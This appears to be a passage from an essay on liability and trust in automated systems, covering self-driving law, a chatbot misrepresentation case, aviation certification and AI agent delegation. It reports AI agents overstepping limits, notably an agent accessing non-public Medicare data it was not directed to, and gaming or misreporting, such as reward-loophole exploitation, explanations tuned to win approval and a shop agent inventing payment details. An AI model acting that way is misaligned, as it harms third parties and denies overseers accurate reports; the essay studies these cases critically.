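Her immunity covers little beyond the driving itself. She must still be fit and qualified to drive, and she is responsible for things like insurance and the condition of the car. The immunity also excludes parking offences and unpaid tolls, among other things. She loses it if the car issues a "transition demand", a request to take over, and she doesn't do so in the time allowed. A user in charge who has fallen asleep could therefore become responsible for the driving without knowing it. She must remain able to respond, much like a driver at SAE Level 3, but she doesn't have to watch the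 road. If a car is authorised to travel without a user in charge, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys.

If the company's car drives dangerously, the regulator can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation, but criminal law doesn't simply treat the company as the driver. Managers can be prosecuted if the company hides safety information or gives false information. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. A British court could consider a name like "Autopilot" under that rule before any crash.

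Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes harm while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to find out which piece of software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. It can reduce its payment if the victim was partly to blame, and it may refuse to cover a policyholder who altered the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

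The immunity protects nobody in an ordinary private car until ministers bring the relevant parts of the 2024 Act into force and authorise particular cars. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, after small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. We do not yet know how courts will treat a confused or sleepy user who misses a transition demand.

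### Chatbots and other software

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page on the same website that contradicted this. Moffatt booked flights at full price and later asked for the reduction. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

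Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no duty to check one part of it against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

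The decision was about negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless about it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The chatbot's mistake alone was therefore not enough to make the airline liable. The airline had given no evidence of how the chatbot worked or of what the company had done to keep its answers accurate. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might do better in another case.

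The decision is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and only superficially analysed, and Sookman (2024) saw it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Sookman's view seems fair, because Rivers would have reached the same result if the airline had made the mistake on a web page. Moffatt does show that a company gains little by describing its software as a delegate responsible for its own actions.

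The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness for some kinds of harm. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs online, but excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product was presented, how people could be expected to use it and whether it could keep learning after it was sold.

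Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effects, the victim may need to show only that they are likely. Someone injured by one of Matthias's learning machines could therefore win without explaining exactly what it had learned. The manufacturer couldn't avoid liability just because the machine had changed since the sale, if the manufacturer still controlled the updates or had designed the machine to learn.

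A company may avoid liability for a defect if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it while the product was under the company's control, although member states can restrict this defence. This test is stricter than asking what a competent engineer would have thought of, because it depends on what anyone could have known. For the autopilot fault that full testing missed, a company would have to show that no available method could have revealed it.

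The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The new directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It would not have compensated Moffatt for losing a few hundred dollars on a plane ticket, or the executive who missed his meeting because Matthias's lifts kept him waiting.

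### What the rules turn on

Naibel Benavides Leon had not delegated any task to the Tesla that led to her death and, as far as anyone knows, had no opinion of its software. Elaine Herzberg was in the same position. If liability depended on trust between the victim and a machine or its maker, neither family would have had a claim.

The driver's trust mattered in the Florida case as evidence of what Tesla should have expected. Bloom asked whether it would be obvious to an average consumer "not to trust" Autopilot to drive largely by itself. But in the same passage she wrote of "relying on" it, and the legal test would have been the same with either word. She needed to know what drivers expected the car to do and whether Tesla had encouraged that expectation. McGee's faith in his "copilot" strengthened the case against Tesla but did not excuse him.

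Supervision matters more, though a duty to supervise doesn't protect everyone else from liability.

| Rule or case | Who had to supervise | Who answered | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | The crew | Airline and manufacturer, subject to appeal | Poor training and information led to the crew's errors |
| Tempe | The operator in the car | The operator, in criminal law | She was not watching the road |
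| Benavides v. Tesla | The driver | Driver and manufacturer, subject to appeal | Inattention, and design or warnings that made it more likely |
| UK Act, with the feature on | Nobody | The company for the driving, the insurer for compensation | The company put forward a car that needs no supervision |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Not the customer | The airline | Carelessness about its own website, and reasonable reliance |

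McGee and the pilots of Flight 447 all had to monitor their machines, but courts still held companies responsible for what made that monitoring fail. The two 737 MAX crashes raised the same issue, because Boeing had relied on pilots to catch a fault in software it hadn't told them about.

The economics of law explains some of this better than any account of trust. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the Key Largo crash, that person seems to be McGee, who only had to keep his eyes on the road. But the answer can change when a court considers all the cars of the same type. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* covers about two million Teslas and lists 467 crashes, with 14 deaths. Nobody can make two million drivers pay attention all the time,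 but Tesla could change the software once and send it to every car. Not all those crashes were Autopilot's fault, so the count doesn't show how many such a change would have prevented. Still, Calabresi's theory explains why a jury might hold the manufacturer partly responsible for a crash that its customer could have avoided by watching the road.

Insurance is a separate consideration, because the party best able to prevent a harm isn't always the one best able to pay for it. McGee could easily have prevented the crash, but few drivers could pay two-thirds of $130 million. An airline or carmaker can spread such a loss over millions of tickets or cars, and British law makes the insurer pay first for the same reason. The insurer's payment doesn't imply that it did anything wrong, so knowing who paid a victim is very little help in judging whether anyone betrayed her.

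These rules also complicate step 6, which depends on existing delegation already containing a division of responsibility that people can apply to AI. Existing delegation contains several divisions that conflict. A captain keeps responsibility for an autopilot that flies nearly the whole route, while a British user in charge could give up responsibility for a car that drives itself. A lawyer couldn't tell which rule applied just from knowing that each of them had delegated a task, or even that each of them trusted the machine.

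## Whether the autopilot comparison holds for AI agents

Autopilots, self-driving cars and an airline's chatbot already fall under different legal rules, so it isn't obvious that AI agents are comparable to any of them. Step 5 of the argument relies on that comparison to conclude that, because people already trust machines, trusting more capable AI differs only in degree.

### How agents could earn the same reliance

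Airlines and crews came to rely on autopilots because the systems worked on flight after flight and engineers fixed the faults that appeared. An agent that books hotels could build up the same kind of record, and might do so faster because one AI model can serve many customers in a day.

The rules for aircraft systems also took a long time to develop. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers on showing that an airliner's systems are safe, dates the agency's first numerical limits on system failures to 1982. Autopilots had been flying airliners for decades by then. A defender of step 5 can say that agents are now at the stage autopilots were at in the 1950s, and that they lack similar limits only because they are new.

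*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, describes how reliance on agents might grow. An agent's reputation would be a public record of its past work. The paper treats trust as an attitude, measured by how strongly the person delegating believes that the agent can do the task within her limits and as she intended. An agent with a poor record might have a spending cap and a person checking its work, while one with a good record would work with few interruptions. If reliance grows this way, step 5 looks right, because the same agent gains freedom gradually.

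However, the paper points out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A record also belongs to a particular system, so if a company replaces the model behind its booking agent, a year of good bookings is evidence about the old model. Manufacturers modify aircraft systems too, but the FAA's guidance has a chapter on assessing changes to aircraft the agency has already approved.

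### Instructions and means

An autopilot has a narrow function that its engineers can write down. When a pilot selects 24,000 feet, the autopilot can get there only by moving the control surfaces, within limits the engineers set. If it levels off at 23,000, everyone can agree it has failed.

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to cut her phone bill. The agent could move her to a cheaper tariff, cancel the insurance on her handset, or write to the company claiming that she has lost her job. All three would lower the bill. She would welcome the first, might not notice the second until she needed to make a claim, and never thought to forbid the third. She hasn't listed these options, so to do what she wants, the agent has to choose among them and respect wishes she hasn't expressed.

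Developers have the same trouble when they train these systems. They reward a system for a score that stands in for what they want, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how a system can exploit loopholes to score highly without doing what they intended. Users may also be glad not to specify how a system should reach a goal. In the die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people were much less honest when they gave a machine a goal than when they had to write its rules.

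A defender of step 5 could reply that the flight management system also chooses means when it plans the aircraft's path. It does, but only from options that engineers have described in advance. She could add that some agents have very little choice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes "atomic execution", where an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, from "open-ended delegation", where it may break an objective into parts and pursue goals of its own along the way. An agent that renames a thousand files according to a fixed rule is much closer to an autopilot than to the agent that wrote to the phone company.

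Even so, it would be hard to rank autopilots and agents by how much trust their tasks require. The paper lists 11 characteristics of a delegated task, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how far success is a matter of taste. Failing to hold altitude is far more serious than sending a bad letter of condolence, but altitude is easier to check and less a matter of taste. It is also easier to correct, since a pilot can fix a wrong altitude within seconds but nobody can unsend a letter. When one task is riskier in one respect and safer in another, there may be no answer to which needs more trust.

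### One failure in a billion hours

The rule behind the FAA's guidance applies to almost every system on an airliner, including the autopilot. Manufacturers have to sort possible failures by how bad their effects would be, and the FAA requires worse failures to be rarer.

| Type of failure | Typical effect | Most the FAA allows per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
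| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen during the entire service life of all aircraft of that type. Its average probability must be "on the order of" 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, though the agency may accept a calculated figure up to three times as high. The limit applies to each catastrophic failure separately. An autopilot failure that pushes the nose down just before touchdown might be catastrophic, but one that switches the autopilot off in the cruise is far less serious because the crew can fly the aircraft.

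At a rate of one such failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have one about every 333 years. No manufacturer could show that the rate is this low by flying the aircraft and waiting. If failures happen at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). With r at one in a billion, that probability falls to 5% after about 3 billion hours, which would take the fleet a thousand years to fly.

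Manufacturers therefore have to show how the system could fail and why the worst failures would need several things to go wrong together. The FAA tells them to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the result isn't catastrophic. If two separate computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA doesn't accept such calculations alone and asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions and data.

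This undermines the history that step 5 relies on. A record of safe flights may have persuaded passengers, but a new system's record could never have shown regulators that it was safe enough. They also needed engineers who understood how the system was built. As Nguyen observes, people who build machine-learning systems often lack that understanding.

Certification can fail too, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring the Federal Aviation Administration to get clearer documentation from manufacturers. The 2024 guidance stresses failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

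Tests of AI agents usually measure the share of tasks that an agent completes, which can't be compared directly with a limit on catastrophic failures. But the FAA's categories help to interpret such figures. Suppose an agent completes 999 of every 1,000 hour-long tasks. It fails once in 1,000 hours, a rate the FAA would allow only for minor failures. The failures would be minor if the agent sorted holiday photographs, but some might be more serious if it paid a company's staff.

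Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time. Agents that notice their mistakes will do better. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which an AI agent ran a small shop for a month. The agent made up payment details, priced goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how often current ones fail, but it shows that an agent can keep working while getting things wrong. An autopilot that detects a fault, by contrast, may disconnect and sound a warning.

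A company could ask a second agent to check the first, much as an aircraft has a second computer. That helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that many agents depend on the same few AI models, so their failures may coincide. Two agents built on the same model could misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, and the second would approve the first one's error.

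### Certifying a system that learns

Aviation regulators are now working out what evidence to ask for when a system learns from data. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explained why their usual methods fall short. Engineers normally start from what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each part, and check the parts against them. They may be unable to fully describe a machine-learning system's behaviour this way, because it depends heavily on the training data. The behaviour may also change with operating conditions or model updates.

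EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers selected and labelled the data, how the system performs in unusual conditions, and how they will monitor it in service. The agency says introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

Most of this is still at the proposal stage. In November 2025 EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal was to follow in 2026, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that also covers "advanced automation", in which the person using the system may be far away or absent. EASA's conference paper lists large language models, on which most AI agents are built, among the emerging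 technologies that authorities and industry would discuss at an event that month. This suggests EASA had not yet settled how to certify them.

EASA's scale for AI, which may encourage a defender of step 5, describes what the person does. At Level 0, AI only gathers and analyses information. It assists people at Level 1, acts under their oversight at Level 2, and may operate with little or no human intervention at Level 3. But EASA bases how much evidence it asks for on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system, so an agent that reorders printer paper without asking anyone would need little evidence at any level.

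EASA also proposes that an AI tool used by an aviation company may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but does need approval if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check. Step 3 treats the absence of checking as a sign of trust, whereas EASA treats it as a reason to demand more evidence about the tool.

### Operators and investigators

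Pilots train for years and airlines test them, though the NTSB and the BEA have both found serious gaps in what crews knew about their automation. Anyone can use an AI agent after a few minutes. This difference in training can matter because supervising an agent can be harder than supervising an autopilot. A pilot can catch many of an autopilot's mistakes by looking at the altimeter, but a user who reads "I have resolved the problem with your files" has only the agent's own account to go on.

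Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that much human oversight of agents consists of approving what an agent did, with no requirement to understand it. Some coding agents prompt a person to allow a command that she can't realistically assess in the time available. An agent may also learn to produce explanations that win approval, in which case it has learned about its supervisor instead of the task.

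Lumbroso proposes that agents record, with each important choice, what would have led them to choose differently. For example, an agent might note that it kept the newer of two versions of a program because the older one refers to a feature the team has deleted. A colleague can check for that reference, but she couldn't check a note saying only that the newer version was better. Lumbroso presents his experiences with agents as illustrations, not controlled evidence, so it is unclear how well such records would work for users who can't judge the reasons.

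Independent investigation has also made it more reasonable to rely on autopilots. After a crash, investigators who neither built nor flew the aircraft read its recorders and publish their findings, so other airlines can learn from them. An agent's mistake may leave no visible damage, and if it happens on a company's own computers, outsiders may learn of it only when the company tells them.

Step 5 is most plausible for an agent that does a small, well-defined task whose result someone can check and undo. It is currently false for an agent with an open-ended goal. Relying on autopilots became reasonable through a good record, narrow functions, analysis of failures, training and independent investigation. More years of good results would give agents only the good record. Regulators and companies could supply some of the rest, but nobody can fully specify in advance what an agent will do if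 its job includes choosing the means.

### What the delegation framework adds

A person can hand over a task just by saying what she wants done. *Intelligent AI Delegation* defines delegation as also requiring her to decide what the agent may do on her behalf, where its role ends, and who is responsible for the result.

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to organise a conference. The *task* is to arrange a venue and food for 200 people in May. The agent's *authority* might be to spend up to $20,000 and see the firm's calendar. Its *boundaries* might be that it can't sign contracts or share the guest list. The firm also decides how often the agent must report and what it must get approval for. If the agent hands the catering to a second agent, it should pass on only the permissions and information that catering requires, such as a food budget and the number of guests.

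The paper also proposes dividing a job until someone can check each part. A firm would find it hard to confirm that an agent has "found the best venue", so it would need to break that request into things it can check more easily, such as the price, the distance from the station and whether the room holds 200 people.

Each agent is then accountable to whoever gave it the task. If the second agent orders the food for the wrong day, the firm has a claim against the first, which can't avoid liability by blaming the second but may try to recover the loss from it. A user can't be expected to inspect every agent in a long chain, so the paper suggests "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

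Building firms and their subcontractors already work much like this. But an agent owns nothing and a customer can't sue it, so a company or person behind it has to be liable. The paper suggests that whoever takes on a task should put up money in advance and lose it if the work is bad. That money would help compensate the firm for 200 missing lunches, but the agent still wouldn't be a proper target of blame, just as Air Canada's chatbot wasn't.

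Step 6 divides responsibility for AI as people divide it for existing forms of delegation, and the framework gives this a workable meaning in contracts between the companies that supply agents. The framework also treats an agent less like an autopilot than like a first officer, who takes on duties along with the controls.

The paper recognises a problem with keeping a person in charge. If agents ask for approval too often, people will start approving without reading. It therefore suggests letting agents carry on with routine work and interrupting the person when the stakes or uncertainty are high. That seems sensible, but it depends on the agent recognising when it is uncertain, and the paper reports that current AI models tend to be overconfident.

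### What people want to hand over and what they want to keep

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person judged one scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

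| Area of life | Average answer (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Across all the scenarios, people wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. For mental health, nearly a third of answers were "none". People were more divided on personal finance than its average suggests, with 17% of answers for handing over everything and almost 19% for nothing.

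Because the question assumed that the AI could do the whole task, people who wanted to keep a task weren't necessarily doubting the AI's ability. Some wanted to keep doing things themselves, and those who worried more that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Even an autopilot that never failed would not appeal to someone who flies small aircraft for pleasure.

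Trust in the agent mattered more. After Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for many other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with an increase of about half a point in how much of the task people wanted the agent to do. People who had used AI for a task before also wanted to hand over more of it. This fits the idea that reliance grows with experience, although people who already liked delegating may have been more likely to try AI. Worry about privacy made no clear difference after the adjustment. On average, people trusted a human worker, or a human and an AI together, more than an AI agent alone. The survey did not define "trust", so respondents used their own interpretations.

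Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described how they would like the AI to do the task. In nearly half of the usable answers, they wanted it to carry out the task or produce the result itself, and in about two-thirds they wanted it to help or work alongside them. A quarter of the answers included both. One person wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy", meaning that the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final decision.

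The survey's figures give this idea only limited support. Just 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final choice for the person. Other respondents may have assumed they would have that control, or thought that working alongside the AI would give them enough. Respondents were also imagining agents rather than using them, and most already knew AI well. The survey is better evidence that people's willingness to delegate varies with the task. Someone who lets an agent book her flights may refuse its help when she is grieving, and a better agent might not change her mind.

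### Who answered for the Medicare access

In June 2026 an AI agent built on an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, the breach happened on 18 June, while OpenAI was evaluating the model, and the company said the agent saw no personal health records.

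OpenAI learned of the access in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said in his opening statement that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

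OpenAI was the only delegator here. It set the task, chose to test the model and was the only party able to supervise it. No customer had asked for the research. Neither the Australian government nor the people Medicare insures had delegated anything to the agent or agreed to rely on it. If Kwon's account is right, OpenAI delegated the research but didn't intend to authorise this way of doing it. An autopilot can also do something its operator didn't intend, such as climb when it should descend, but it can't decide to look for an answer on someone else's computer.

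If a human researcher at OpenAI had done the same thing, the inquiry could have asked him why he thought he was allowed to. He might have been to blame even if the company had instructed him perfectly. The agent couldn't answer for its actions in this way, so all the questions went to the company. This need not leave a responsibility gap, since the company may have been careless in how it set up or watched its tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they misuse the internet. Whether it should have done so before June depends on what its staff could have foreseen, which isn't clear from the apology.

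Responsibility for the delay is much clearer, because people decided when to tell Australia and whom to contact. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He called the response "not good enough", and the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

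Kwon also agreed that the access might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. OpenAI discovered its own agent's access, investigated it first and decided when to disclose it. The Australian government has since begun its own review and is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which Information Age says OpenAI would welcome. Compulsory reporting would bring agents a little closer to aviation, where airlines must report crashes.

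When Kwon said that OpenAI had work to do to "rebuild trust with the Australian people", he meant trust in the company. Hawley's account fits this use if companies can be trusted at all, because OpenAI can make commitments about its tests and keep or break them. Few Australians could have trusted the agent itself under any account of trust, because the public didn't know it existed.

Kwon's appearance at the hearing gave Australians someone to question, but the government was still considering whether the access had broken Australian law. A law that punishes only deliberate access would be hard to apply to a company whose staff never chose to enter the site.
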